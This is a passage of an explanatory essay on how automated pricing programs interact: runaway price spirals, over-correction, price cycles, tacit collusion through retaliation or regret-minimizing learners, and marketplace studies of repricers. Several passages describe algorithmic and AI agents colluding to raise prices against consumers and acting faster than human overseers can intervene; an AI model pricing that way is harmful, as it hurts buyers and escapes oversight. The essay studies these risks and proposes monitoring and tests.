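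The error dies out if and only if the fraction corrected per round is above zero and below 2cos(*k*π/(2*k* + 1)), where *k* is the age of the data in rounds. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, credits this result to earlier work, some of it from population biology.

| Age of the data, in rounds | Largest safe correction, as a share of the error |
|---|---|
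| 0 | 200% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 45% |

In this example the fault lies in a single program, since the swings would appear even if the rival never changed its price.

Matsunaga's own contribution covers pairs of quantities that affect each other, where the interaction alone can cause instability. For example, seller A might keep raising its price for as long as B's is above normal, while B keeps cutting its price for as long as A's is above normal. Any correction, however small, then makes the prices swing more and more widely, even if both sellers act on current data. If each seller moves by half of the other's deviation from normal, the swings grow by about 12% a round. If either price is held at its normal level, the other stops moving.

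### Three or more sellers

Eisen expected even more bizarre results with more than two sellers. To study larger groups, mathematicians put the sellers' reactions in a table called a matrix, with a row and a column for each seller. Each entry is how much the row's seller changes its price when the column's seller raises its price by a dollar.

When the same reactions repeat, the prices usually fall into fixed proportions to one another. From then on, each application of the matrix multiplies any disturbance by the same factor, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If this factor is below 1, the prices settle, and if it is above 1, the disturbance grows without limit. When some reactions are negative, the test uses the eigenvalue's absolute value. For the 2011 booksellers the eigenvalue is 1.126, the square root of 1.2684, because each application of the matrix represents one reaction and a full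 round takes two.

When each seller responds to a higher rival price by raising its own, we can test whether prices settle without computing eigenvalues. Feyzmahdavian and colleagues use the fact that prices settle if and only if there is a set of deviations above the resting prices, one for each seller, that the sellers' reactions would all reduce. For the sellers who averaged dollars with a weight of 0.8, deviations of $100 for profnath and $110 for bordeebook work, since the reactions reduce them to about $88 and $102. No such pair exists for the original rules, because profnath's deviation would have to be more than 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and bordeebook's more than 1.27 times profnath's.

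Adding sellers who undercut does surprisingly little to offset one large markup. If sellers form a ring in which each sets its price as a multiple of the next one's, prices climb when the product of all the multiples is above 1. It would take 141 sellers who each undercut by 0.17% to cancel a single markup of 27%.

But one seller who keeps a fixed price can stop the climb, even without intending to, if the others follow the lowest price. If a third bookseller had listed a new copy at a fixed $150, and profnath's rule had been to undercut the cheapest new copy by 0.17%, profnath would have stayed at about $149.75 and bordeebook at about $190.

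The number of sellers can also determine the outcome, even if no seller changes its rule. *Dynamics and Stability in Retail Competition* (2015) describes the Cournot-Theocharis model, a standard starting point in economics, in which firms choose how much to sell rather than what to charge. Each round, every firm picks the quantity that would earn it the most if the others repeated their last quantities. With the model's straight-line demand, each firm cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit its rivals supply.

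Suppose every firm starts one unit above its resting output. With two firms, each sees the other producing one unit too many and drops to half a unit below its resting output, so the error halves each round. With three, each sees two excess units from the others and drops to one unit below, so the market oscillates forever. With four, each sees three excess units and drops to 1.5 units below, then rises to 2.25 above, and the swings keep growing. These firms have an anchor because they know both demand and their own costs, but their output still moves away from the resting point because together they correct the same error several times over. The instability depends on all the firms moving at once, using last round's figures. If they take turns and each sees the latest quantities, output settles for any number of firms.

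### Price cycles

The kettle sellers' daily cycle came from an arbitrary reset rule, but economists have known for a century that sellers may have good reasons to behave in much the same way. In what economists call an Edgeworth cycle, sellers repeatedly undercut each other until prices jump back to a high level. Francis Edgeworth described something like it in 1925, for two sellers who could not produce enough to serve the whole market. According to *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (Holt, Igami and Scheidegger, 2021), he was more interested in showing that prices would never settle than in a regular pattern, and used the word "cycle" only once.

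The modern theory comes from Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988), which shows that price cycles can arise without limits on production. In the model, two firms with identical goods take turns setting a price, and each looks only at the other's current price. The worked example, rescaled to whole dollars, allows seven prices from $0 to $6. Production costs nothing, and buyers purchase 6 units minus one for each dollar of the price. A firm with the market to itself therefore earns $0, $5, $8, $9, $8, $5 and $0 at the seven prices respectively, so a monopolist's best price is $3.

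In the cycling version, each firm responds to a price of $5 or $6 by charging $4, and the firms then undercut each other by a dollar at a time until the price is zero. A firm facing a price of zero chooses at random between staying at zero and jumping to $5. If it values future profits almost as much as present ones, the paper's formula gives a 30% chance of staying and a 70% chance of jumping.

The firms choose at random because each would rather have the other jump first. Suppose A jumps to $5. B goes to $4 and earns 8, A goes to $3 and earns 9, B goes to $2 and earns 8, A goes to $1 and earns 5, and B goes to zero. A has earned 14 and B 16. If A always jumped, B would always wait for it. For a similar reason, the simple cycle in which one seller resets whenever the price reaches the floor is not an equilibrium in the laboratory market of Hillenbrand and colleagues. At least one seller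 could do better with another rule.

Maskin and Tirole also give a second pair of rules for the same seven prices, under which the price stays at the monopoly level of $3 because any cut would set off a costly price war. Costs, demand and the number of firms are the same in both cases, so whether the price cycles or stays fixed depends on which rules the firms have adopted. It is therefore risky to predict a set of repricers' behavior from market conditions alone.

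Later work found cycles under more realistic conditions. Noel (2004), in *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, searched for equilibria by computer and found cycles in many settings, including markets where the firms' goods differ. The best-known real examples are petrol prices. Holt and colleagues found that stations with cycling prices had higher margins than other stations in two Australian states but lower margins in Germany. A price cycle alone therefore doesn't prove either collusion or healthy competition.

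Holt and colleagues caution that the theory's cycles come from firms reacting to each other, so if a monopolist's prices show the same pattern, the cause must be different. This applies equally to repricers. They mention pricing programs that exploit differences between customers as one possible cause.

### The IBM pricebots

More than a decade before anyone noticed the $23.7 million book, researchers at IBM simulated markets in which repricers, which they called pricebots, set the prices. *Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) describes a market with 1,000 buyers and five sellers of the same good. Each unit cost 0.5 to make, and each buyer would pay up to 1 for it. A quarter of the buyers chose a seller at random. The rest used a price-comparison program, or shopbot, and bought from the cheapest seller.

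They compared three pricing rules, which needed very different amounts of information:

- The game-theoretic rule draws a random price from a distribution calculated so that no seller gains by departing from it, provided that everyone uses it.
- The myopically optimal rule uses full information about the buyers and the rivals' current prices. It picks the price that would earn the most if no rival ever responded.
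- The derivative-following rule uses no information about buyers or rivals. It nudges the price by a small random amount, continues in the same direction while profit rises, and turns round when profit falls.

Five myopically optimal sellers produced endless price wars. They undercut each other by 0.002 at a time, from a price of 1 down to about 0.531, where the next seller to move earned more by giving up the comparison shoppers and charging 1. The cheapest seller, at price *P*, gets 80% of all sales (75% from comparison shoppers and 5% from random ones) and earns 0.8 × (*P* − 0.5) per buyer. A seller who charges 1 keeps only its random 5% and earns 0.025. The two profits are equal at *P* = 0.53125. Below that price, one seller went back up to 1, the others soon followed, and the undercutting began again.

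*Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) repeated the comparison with different assumptions. Production was free, and buyers differed in what they would pay. Half of the buyers compared all the prices, a quarter compared two, and a quarter looked at only one. The price wars reappeared, and the rules ranked in the same order.

| Rule used by all five sellers | Profit per seller and buyer, 1999 model | Profit per seller and buyer, 2000 model |
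|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic | 0.0255 | 0.0129 |
| Myopically optimal | 0.0515 | 0.0337 |
| Derivative-following | 0.0841 | 0.0387 |
| Perfect cartel, for comparison | 0.1000 | 0.0500 |

The least informed sellers, the derivative followers, earned the most because their prices drifted up towards the monopoly level. Price wars among them end easily. If one cuts its price by too little to undercut a rival, its profit falls, so it raises its price, and the rival can soon do the same.

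A better-informed competitor disrupts that calm. In the 2000 model, one myopically optimal seller among four derivative followers earned 0.0690, while each of the four earned 0.0225. Any seller free to choose would switch to the myopically optimal rule, until all five used it and earned less than they had at the start. Kephart and colleagues compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

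When all five sellers used the same rule, the one that repriced fastest made the most profit, because it undercut others more often than they undercut it. Greenwald and Kephart thought this could start an arms race in which repricers flood the comparison sites with requests for prices.

The 2000 paper describes a possible loop between two booksellers. Books.com already set its price only when a customer asked for it, by checking three rivals and going slightly lower. If one of those rivals, Borders, adopted the same policy, each shop would need the other's price before it could set its own, and "an endless pricing loop could be generated". This loop would have hung the two programs before any price appeared, so it is not a forecast of the 2011 spiral, but both come from overlooking that a rule's input can depend on its own output.

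The price wars did not always help buyers. In another IBM model, brokers sold news articles and chose both their prices and their subjects. When some subjects were more popular than others, the brokers competed for the popular ones and left readers with other interests unserved, so buyers as a group often lost despite lower prices. The market was more stable when brokers optimized less thoroughly. Brokers who considered only a limited number of options, mostly close to what they were already doing, had long calm periods in which each kept to its own subject.

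The simulations have only a handful of sellers, and the myopically optimal rule needs knowledge of buyers that real sellers seldom have, as Kephart and colleagues admit. The cycles also depend on how much buyers care about price. In a version where sellers offered different qualities, price wars broke out if buyers were sensitive enough to price. Still, the simulations are evidence against the idea that only crude rules go wrong, because the sellers in the endless price wars knew their costs and customers exactly.

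### Three patterns

The word "spiral" covers at least three different patterns, and a good price record should usually be enough to tell them apart.

| Pattern | What it looks like | What causes it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift without an anchor | Prices move steadily one way, in a straight line on a logarithmic scale if the rules use percentages | Nothing outside the loop pulls prices back | An anchor with enough weight; failing that, a sensible floor and ceiling |
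| Over-reaction with delay | Prices or quantities swing to both sides of a resting point, and the swings grow | Corrections are too strong for the age of the data or the number of agents making them | Smaller corrections, fresher data, or taking turns |
| Undercut-and-reset cycle | Many small cuts, then one large rise, over and over | Undercutting pays until the price is low, and then a jump pays more | Different rules or incentives, such as buyers who care less about price |

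The 2011 book is a case of drift. An agent that knew what the book cost elsewhere, or what a biologist would pay for it, could have kept the price reasonable by giving that information enough weight. This supports the view that better agents would avoid the Amazon failure. But the Cournot firms had the same kind of information and over-reacted, and the myopically optimal pricebots had it and cycled. Neither the firms nor the pricebots expected their rivals to respond.

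## Theory for agents that have goals, remember and anticipate

Suppose the two booksellers of 2011 had used programs that tried to earn as much as possible, instead of multiplying each other's prices. Imagine that a new copy costs its seller $10, and that weekly sales are 100 copies minus two for every dollar of the price. A seller with no competition would face these choices:

| Price | Copies sold | Weekly profit |
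|---|---|---|
| $20 | 60 | $600 |
| $30 | 40 | $800 |
| $31 | 38 | $798 |
| $40 | 20 | $600 |
| $50 | 0 | $0 |

Raising the price from $30 to $31 earns an extra dollar on each of the 38 copies that still sell, but it loses two sales that would have made $20 profit each. Total profit falls by $2, so a profit-maximizing seller stops at $30. Demand therefore anchors the price to what buyers will pay.

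Such a seller would still charge $30 if its rival asked $2,198,177.95. Its price no longer follows the rival's, which breaks the loop. If profnath alone had maximized profit, and bordeebook had kept charging 1.270589 times profnath's price, bordeebook's price would have stayed at $38.12.

Demand limits prices even when one seller's cost is the other's price, as Eisen suspected was the case in 2011. Suppose bordeebook buys each copy from profnath, resells it to loyal customers whose demand is as described above, and maximizes its profit, while profnath keeps undercutting it by 0.17%. Bordeebook's best price is halfway between its cost and $50, so its price settles at $49.92 and profnath's at $49.83. Bordeebook does poorly, selling about one copy every six weeks.

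### When demand stops working as an anchor

A program has to learn about demand, but many products sell too rarely for it to learn much. If a book sells once every 26 weeks on average at a sensible price, 96% of weeks pass without a sale, and the chance of no sale in six weeks, roughly the length of the 2011 climb, is 79%. Once the price is too high for any buyer, profit is zero whether the price is $60 or $2 million, so past results give the program no reason to lower it.

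The owner may also give the program a proxy for profit as its goal. A higher price is always better for a program that maximizes the margin on each listed copy, while one that maximizes its time in the Buy Box will cut its price until something stops it. Either program can pursue its goal competently and still have nothing to keep its price near a particular level.

A program can also go wrong by treating a rival's price as evidence of what buyers will pay. Suppose the book costs $10 and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The program has this information, and it assumes that its rival has already found the most profitable price. If the rival charges $30, the program infers that demand reaches zero at $50 and charges $30 too. If the rival charges $1,000, it infers that demand reaches zero at $1,990 and charges $1,000. Each inference follows from the assumption, but the program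 ends up copying its rival's price. If two sellers set prices this way and each adds 2% for better service, prices double about every 18 rounds until one seller responds to its missing sales.

### Memory and retaliation

When two sellers offer identical copies, each can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other. If they compete only once, this pushes the price down to about $10, the competitive price. Programs that remember past prices are in what game theorists call a repeated game, where each player's move can depend on the other's earlier moves, so they can punish a price cut.

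Suppose sellers A and B both charge $30, split the sales and earn $400 a week each. If A cuts its price to $29, it sells 42 copies that week and earns $798, a gain of $398. But if both programs respond to any cut with one week at $10 before returning to $30, A earns nothing the next week instead of $400. The cut then does not pay, provided A values next week's money almost as much as this week's. Faster repricing makes cutting even less attractive. If B reacts within 15 minutes and sales are steady, A gains only 59 cents before the retaliation starts.

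The general result about such threats is called the folk theorem. As *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it for pricing, any pair of prices that gives both sellers at least their competitive profit can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. In an equilibrium, neither seller gains by changing its strategy alone. The theorem requires sellers to care enough about the future. The table shows how much they must care in the bookselling example if any price cut sets off a permanent price war at $10.

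| Shared price | Each seller's weekly profit | Most a seller can earn in one week by cutting | Least a seller must value a dollar of next week's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $300 | $558 | 46 cents |
| $30 | $400 | $798 | 50 cents |
| $40 | $300 | $800 | 63 cents |
| $49 | $39 | $800 | 95 cents |
| $50 or more | $0 | $800 | no value is enough |

No threat can hold the price at $50 or more, because the sellers have no profit to lose at that price. Profit-seeking sellers with memory would therefore not sustain a price like the book's $23.7 million, but they could keep charging $30 for a $10 book indefinitely. The theorem doesn't imply that they will, since the competitive price is also an equilibrium.

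In simulations by Calvano and others, simple learning programs discovered retaliation by trial and error, without a programmer having thought of it. Reid and colleagues point out that this failure, unlike most of those they discuss, usually benefits the organization that runs the agent and harms consumers. The people with the best access to the agent's records therefore have the least reason to look for it.

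### Sellers who minimize regret

*The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, published in Quanta Magazine in October 2025, reports on work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that casts doubt on whether regulators could prevent high prices by requiring pricing programs that cannot make threats. That remedy could work if threats were the only route to high prices.

The work concerns programs that minimize regret, which is the extra profit a seller would have made by charging the best single price throughout, given what its rival charged. A no-regret program guarantees that average regret per round shrinks toward zero. A stricter type, the no-swap-regret program, also ensures that the seller could not have gained much by replacing every use of one price with another, such as charging $28 each time it charged $30. In 2024 the computer scientist Jason Hartline and two graduate students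 showed that if both sellers use no-swap-regret programs, prices end up competitive.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens if only one seller does. The other seller picks its prices at random from a fixed distribution and ignores its rival, so it cannot make threats. In their simplest model, costs are zero and a buyer purchases from the cheaper seller at any price up to a maximum.

Suppose the maximum price is $100. The random seller charges $100 in 37% of rounds and otherwise a price between $37 and $100, with lower prices more likely. With the right odds, the learning seller averages about $37 a round at every price in that range. For example, it wins 74% of rounds at $50 and 37% just below $100. A slight change in the odds then makes a price just below $100 the best one, and the learning seller finds it. The random seller undercuts it in the other 63% of rounds and also averages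 about $37 a round. The buyer pays about $74 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can only prove that prices reach a smaller fraction of the monopoly price in general, but their numerical results support the same 74%. They also prove that a no-swap-regret seller and a suitable random seller can be in equilibrium, so neither has a reason to switch programs. The random seller's exact odds matter little, because high prices emerge as long as the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random.

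Researchers disagree about what to call this. Hartline told Quanta Magazine that it isn't collusion, which is "a two-way thing". He would solve the wider problem by allowing only no-swap-regret programs. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the paper, has no remedy and notes that a seller can have regret simply by being "kind of dumb", which has never been illegal. The random seller doesn't react to anything, so there is no feedback loop as in an Amazon-type spiral, and a search for loops would miss the problem.

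Whether a pricing program contributes to high prices also depends on the program its rival uses. In the simplest model, prices become competitive when both sellers use common no-regret methods that favor whichever price has earned the most on average so far.

### Learning that never settles

Learning programs may never reach an equilibrium, where sellers could stop changing their prices. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studies two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by gradually playing a move more often when it does better than their average. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. When a tie is worth nothing, the players circle around the equilibrium in regular patterns and never reach it. When a tie gives one player a small gain at the other's expense, some starting points lead to chaos, meaning that tiny differences at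 the start grow until nobody can predict the long-run path. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind a given starting point will produce.

These players remember all past results equally, adjust in very small steps, and do not try to predict each other. Chaos does not lower their long-run average payoffs, which match those at equilibrium, although payoffs vary more from round to round. Sato and colleagues point out that a player with even a crude ability to extrapolate could exploit an opponent who moves in a regular pattern. They conjecture that two sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach the equilibrium or become chaotic, because then neither can gain by predicting the other.

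*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) examines games with 50 possible moves per player and randomly drawn payoffs. The players also favor moves that have done well, but the rate at which they forget old results can vary. Longer memory made learning less stable. Strategies usually settled when memories were short and one player's gain was close to the other's loss, and tended to cycle or become chaotic when memories were long and the two players' payoffs were unrelated.

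Galla and Farmer argue that a careful observer could learn to predict a simple cycle, but that no realistic amount of data would be enough to predict the most complex chaos. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on past data. Pricing is easier to learn than their random games in one respect, because charging $29 usually has almost the same result as charging $28, whereas the payoffs of neighboring moves in a random game are unrelated. Their results therefore show that unstable learning is common among complicated games, but not that it is common in retail.

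In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that in random games with many possible moves, the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

Chaos can also hurt everyone involved. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) models a large population that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two roads, each of which gets worse as more people choose it. Suppose the ideal split puts 60% on the main road, and 70% start there. If everyone adjusts moderately, the paper's formula puts 59% on the main road in the next round, then 60%. If everyone reacts four times as strongly, the share goes from 70% to 24%, then 99.8%, 13%, 99.9% and 38%.

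If drivers learn fast enough, such swings can provably become chaotic. Average travel times then rise even though average use of each road stays at its ideal level, so a monthly traffic count would not reveal the problem. Drivers who adjust slowly do settle, so the instability comes from how strongly they react, as with the over-correcting firms in the Cournot model.

None of these learners reason about what the others will do next. Such reasoning can keep a cycle going, at least in a game that rewards it, although economists have argued that it should help behavior settle down. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had people play a game that resembles rock-paper-scissors and rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the group. The groups fell into stable cycles, driven by players anticipating each other about two steps deep.

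### The case for destabilizing loops

Hammond and colleagues, writing in February 2025, expect destabilizing loops among advanced AI agents for several reasons. One is that competition pushes firms toward agents that act faster than their human overseers, who then have less time to step in. Another is that a vast number of agents that look independent may run on a handful of models. If these agents read the same signal in the same way, they may all buy or sell at once. Hammond and colleagues cite the 2010 Flash Crash in the US stock market as an example of what fast trading programs can contribute to.

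The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues applies the argument to agents that belong to different organizations. A shared market can link agents whether or not they model one another, so better reasoning about rivals would not by itself remove the link. Firms are also likely to rent models from the same few providers, and no firm can check which model its counterparties use unless the marketplace requires disclosure. Reid and colleagues consider the possibility of fast, large-scale loops outside high-frequency trading to be new.

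Both arguments combine faults that agents share with failures that arise from their interaction. Using a variety of models should make it less likely that many agents make the same mistake at once. It would help less with how the agents then react to each other if all the models had learned to switch to the cheapest supplier.

Shared models could also make prices too stable. Hammond and colleagues discuss the idea that an agent facing a near-copy of itself might reason that the copy will choose whatever it chooses. Two such booksellers could both settle on $30 without any threat, because each would expect the other to match a cut to $29 at the same moment. Simpler programs can reach the same result without reasoning. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work by Hansen and others in which two identical programs with no randomness always try the same prices together, so neither ever undercuts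 the other and learns that doing so is profitable.

Hammond and colleagues had little evidence for their warnings when they wrote. They knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems, and most of the research they drew on used simple learners in small, abstract games. One of their few examples with large models is a loop between GPT-4, which could describe images, and the image generator DALL-E 3. The loop's output was stable or unstable depending on the starting input.

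To slow feedback loops, Reid and colleagues propose market-wide monitoring, automatic pauses, and mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. The delays would give people time to respond. But they could also worsen over-correction, as outdated data can, unless each agent waits to see the effect of one action before choosing the next.

### The reply, and how to test it

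A capable agent can notice an absurd input and stop. An agent that saw the used copies on the book's page, or knew what books cost, would have had good reason to distrust a price of $1.7 million. It could also have stopped the climb without its rival's cooperation.

This is a strong reply to the book incident but a weaker one to the other failures. A price of $30 for a $10 book doesn't look absurd, and an agent that sees only today's traffic won't find it odd that a main road is nearly empty one day and full the next. An agent may also notice a strange price and keep following it because it was instructed to stay just below the rival's price. If many agents find a price suspicious and withdraw from the market at the same moment, their correlated withdrawal can move the price further.

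The two sides expect different results from experiments in which researchers give language-model agents control of prices or purchases.

| Experiment | Expected if capable agents can stop a loop | Expected if interaction still causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one of the two booksellers' rules with an agent that sees costs, sales and outside prices | Prices settle at a level buyers will pay | Prices climb until nobody buys |
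| Show the agent only its rival's price | It uses general knowledge to reject absurd prices | It treats the rival's price as evidence and follows it |
| Start with prices 20% too high instead of thousands of times too high | The error shrinks | The error persists or grows |
| Add more shopping agents that all watch the same sellers | Swings in demand stay about the same size relative to the market | Swings grow |
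| Replace a population that shares one model with a mixture of models | Little changes | Swings become smaller |

Each experiment also needs a comparison run that replays a fixed recording of the other agents' actions, to rule out a single agent's error or a fault the agents share.

To test whether retaliation is keeping prices high and stable, researchers can force one seller to cut its price for a single round and watch how the other responds. If retaliation is the cause, the rival should cut its price too, and both should later return to the old level. Erasing the agents' memory of past prices should also bring prices down. If prices stay high without memory, something else is the cause, perhaps that the agents reason alike or that one seller never reacts at all.

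In markets that swing, it would also be useful to vary how long a record of past rounds the agents can see. If Galla and Farmer's results carry over to language-model agents, a shorter record should calm these markets. But if the agents use the record to recognize a cycle and stop following it, a shorter record should make the swings worse.

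## What marketplace data show about repricers in ordinary use

In theory, two repricers can undercut each other down to a floor, move prices in cycles, hold a high price, or run away as the two booksellers' programs did in 2011. Researchers who recorded prices on real marketplaces found a lot of undercutting, some cycles and some raised prices. None of them counted runaways, in which repricers reacting to each other push prices far above what any buyer would pay or far below what any seller would willingly accept.

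### Spotting repricers from the outside

Amazon does not show which sellers use repricers, so Chen, Mislove and Wilson, in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), inferred this from prices. They recorded offers every 25 minutes on 837 best-selling products for twelve weeks in late 2014, and on 1,000 for six weeks in 2015. Some products appeared in both sets, so the total was 1,641. They compared each seller's price with the lowest price among the other sellers, the second-lowest price, and Amazon's own. They classified a seller as algorithmic if its price moved closely with one of these three prices and changed at least 20 times.

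This method identified 543 sellers, who made up 2.4% of all sellers in the data but 38% of those who had changed the price of some product at least 20 times. With a minimum of ten changes instead of 20, the count would have been 918. Chen and colleagues had no list of actual repricer users to check these numbers, so they could have missed repricers whose rivals rarely changed their prices and included a few people who diligently changed prices by hand.

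Calzolari and Hanspach cite the study as showing that repricers set roughly 30% of prices on Amazon's US marketplace. That figure probably comes from the 513 products, or 31% of the sample, that had at least one algorithmic seller. Other sellers of the same products may well have set their prices by hand.

Of the sellers who followed the lowest price, 70% stayed within a dollar of it. Buy Box prices also changed more often where algorithmic sellers were active. Over the six weeks in 2015, the Buy Box price never changed for 20% of the products without such a seller, compared with 2% of the products with one. Repricers may not have caused all of that difference, since sellers have more reason to use one where competition is already strong.

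Prices did not always fall to the sellers' minimums. One seller was willing to go as low as $12 but usually charged more, by up to 40%, because the two rivals whose prices it matched seldom went that low.

### What happens when a seller switches a repricer on

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (2026), by the economist Leon Musolff, uses data from a repricing company. Musolff therefore knew which sellers used a repricer and could compare the same offer before and after its seller switched the software on. The table shows the average changes across 27,314 offers, converted from logarithms to percentages.

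| Days after switching on | Seller's own price | Buy Box price | Seller's share of time in the Buy Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9% | +0.1% | +5.7 points |
| 5 | −8.8% | −1.4% | +9.9 points |
| 15 | −11.9% | −4.5% | +11.3 points |
| 30 | −13.7% | −6.0% | +9.5 points |
| 60 | −15.4% | −9.1% | +9.1 points |

At first, the new user undercut its rivals, and the Buy Box price did not change. Over the next two months the Buy Box price fell too, which suggests that rivals responded. By the study's estimate, market prices fell 9.67% overall. Sellers have a strong reason to undercut, because a 1% price cut by a rival can reduce a seller's demand through the Buy Box by more than half.

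It is unclear whether the users earned more. Sales and profits seem to have fallen for the 4,035 offers whose sellers reported them. But Musolff warns that these sellers were unusual, and their prices barely changed after they switched the repricer on.

Repricing companies have responded to price wars by offering resets, which periodically return a seller's price to its maximum. One tool has a "Yo-Yo" rule that can raise the price for 20 minutes every three hours. Another resets prices at the time of day with the fewest past sales "in order to help drive prices up". In a typical day-long cycle, the price jumps between 2 am and 5 am Chicago time, when the seller has few sales to lose.

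Resets worked in markets with fewer than six serious competitors. A seller that began using them immediately raised its own highest price by about 13%. Rivals' highest prices hardly moved for a month, but after 90 days both they and the Buy Box price were about 8% higher, and both eventually rose by 11.4%. A program that always undercuts the lowest price should follow a rise within hours, so people changing prices or settings by hand may explain some of the delay.

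In Musolff's model, two sellers who only undercut push the price down to cost, and so do two who both use resets. If one undercuts and the other resets, the price cycles, and the resetter can choose a cycle that averages close to the monopoly price. For the $10 book with a most profitable price of $30, a cycle that repeatedly fell from $40 to $20 would average $30. With a second undercutter, the reset fails because the two undercutters keep following each other's low prices and ignore it. This fits Musolff's finding of weaker and less certain effects in crowded markets.

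Cycles were rare even though every product in the sample had at least one seller with a repricer. Exactly one offer on a product was cycling 1.49% of the time. When at least one offer was cycling, two were cycling 35.31% of the time. These figures suggest that a product had a cycling offer about 2.3% of the time. The true share could be higher, because Musolff counted a cycle only if it had at least seven steps and belonged to a run of at least four.

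Two sellers who match each other's prices may also settle at a high price and stay there. A researcher who has price records but no reliable figures for the sellers' costs would struggle to tell this from ordinary competition.

### Higher or lower prices?

Studies of other retailers and marketplaces also find effects in both directions. Wieting and Sapi, in *Algorithms in the Marketplace* (2021), followed about 2,800 popular products for more than two months on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. Algorithmic sellers sometimes raised the Buy Box price and sometimes lowered it. They also benefited from each other's presence, which Wieting and Sapi consider consistent with collusion. A 2024 paper by the same two economists and Philip Hanspach found that the effect on profit margins depended on the structure of the market, according to Calzolari and Hanspach.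 The researchers did not have access to the sellers' programs, but they showed that simple rules could produce the price patterns they saw.

Prices can also rise because some sellers react faster than others. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2021) collected hourly prices from five large online retailers. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, but the intervals differed, and the faster retailers appeared to use automatic rules based on rivals' prices. In their model, all the firms can charge higher prices if just one gets better pricing technology.

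For example, suppose two retailers buy an item for $10. Each sells 40 a day, minus 4 for every dollar of its own price and plus 3 for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices at the same moment, each does best at $16 and earns $144 a day. Now suppose one retailer sets its price once a week, while the other updates every hour to whatever price earns it the most. The slow retailer knows that a low price will draw a low price in reply, so it charges $17.17. The fast one charges $16.44. The slow retailer earns $148 a day and the fast one earns $166.

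Customers pay more, although neither retailer has threatened the other. Prices do not rise without limit, because the fast retailer adds only 37.5 cents for each extra dollar the slow one charges. Brown and MacKay's data show that real retailers change prices at different speeds and follow each other's prices, but they cannot directly show what the same retailers would have charged if all had been equally fast.

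Advertising also affects prices, because sellers bid for visibility in search results and pass on some of the cost. Zhao and Berman (2025) studied pricing and advertising together in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, using data from nearly 2,400 Amazon product searches repeated over time (Knowledge at Wharton, *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*). Prices were lower in categories where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers considered few options. One possible reason is that sellers whose algorithms avoid bidding against each other spend less on advertising and can charge less.

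Most of these studies only observe the market. For a doctoral paper called *Algorithms in the Wild*, Bramante instead ran a custom-built repricer on an online marketplace to see how commercial repricers would respond. The commercial repricers were often less sophisticated than expected, but even simple ones could behave collusively under some market conditions.

### How often do prices run away?

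The famous incidents don't show how common runaways are, because nobody knows what share of cases becomes public. Ten publicly known runaways would imply a total of 20 if half of all cases become public, but 10,000 if one in a thousand does.

Chen and colleagues' sample comes closest to one that researchers chose before anything strange had happened. They mention the 2011 book and say they saw no such problem in their data. But finding none among 1,641 products is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as about one in 550 among similar products over similar periods. At that rate, a marketplace with ten million such products would have about 18,000 runaway prices.

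Chen and colleagues also studied best-sellers, where runaway prices were least likely. These products have many sellers, and any one of them may stop a climb by keeping a fixed price, whereas the 2011 book had only two sellers of new copies. Popular products were a good choice for their study of competition, but their result provides little evidence about rare ones.

The study's first recording period ended on December 8, 2014, four days before the RepricerExpress failure put goods on sale for a penny. A few more days of data might have captured one of the worst known failures, but they would have revealed little about how often such failures normally happen. That failure also probably came from a fault that many sellers shared.

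Musolff's data cover hundreds of thousands of products, but Musolff searched them for falling prices. Musolff defined a price war as at least seven cuts in a row, each between one cent and $5 and no more than ten hours apart. The definition of a cycle also requires a series of cuts. The 2011 book would have met neither definition, because its price kept rising.

A researcher could reverse the test and look for two sellers who repeatedly raise their prices in turn. The ten-hour limit would have to be longer, since the booksellers changed their prices only once a day. Including products with few sales and few sellers would also help. Until someone runs such a search, the frequency of runaways is unknown.

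### Limits set by sellers and marketplaces

In a repricer that uses resets, the maximum price a seller enters is both a safety limit and the price to which the program jumps when rivals' prices fall too low. A seller who enters $10,000, expecting never to reach it, could find a $20 kettle listed at that price after the first reset.

Amazon checks for pricing errors and also acts against high prices that are not obvious mistakes. According to Germany's Federal Cartel Office, offers that Amazon classifies as "significantly high" or "uncompetitive" lose access to the Buy Box, rank lower or disappear in search results, and may lose advertising. *A Price Conscious Marketplace and Market Efficiency*, an analysis from the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, quotes the office's description.

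The German regulator objects to these controls because they may restrict sellers' freedom to set prices. A rule that protects buyers from absurd prices can also give a marketplace power over ordinary ones. The regulator published a preliminary legal assessment on June 2, 2025, and in a preliminary decision on February 5, 2026, it told Amazon to stop or change the practice within nine months.

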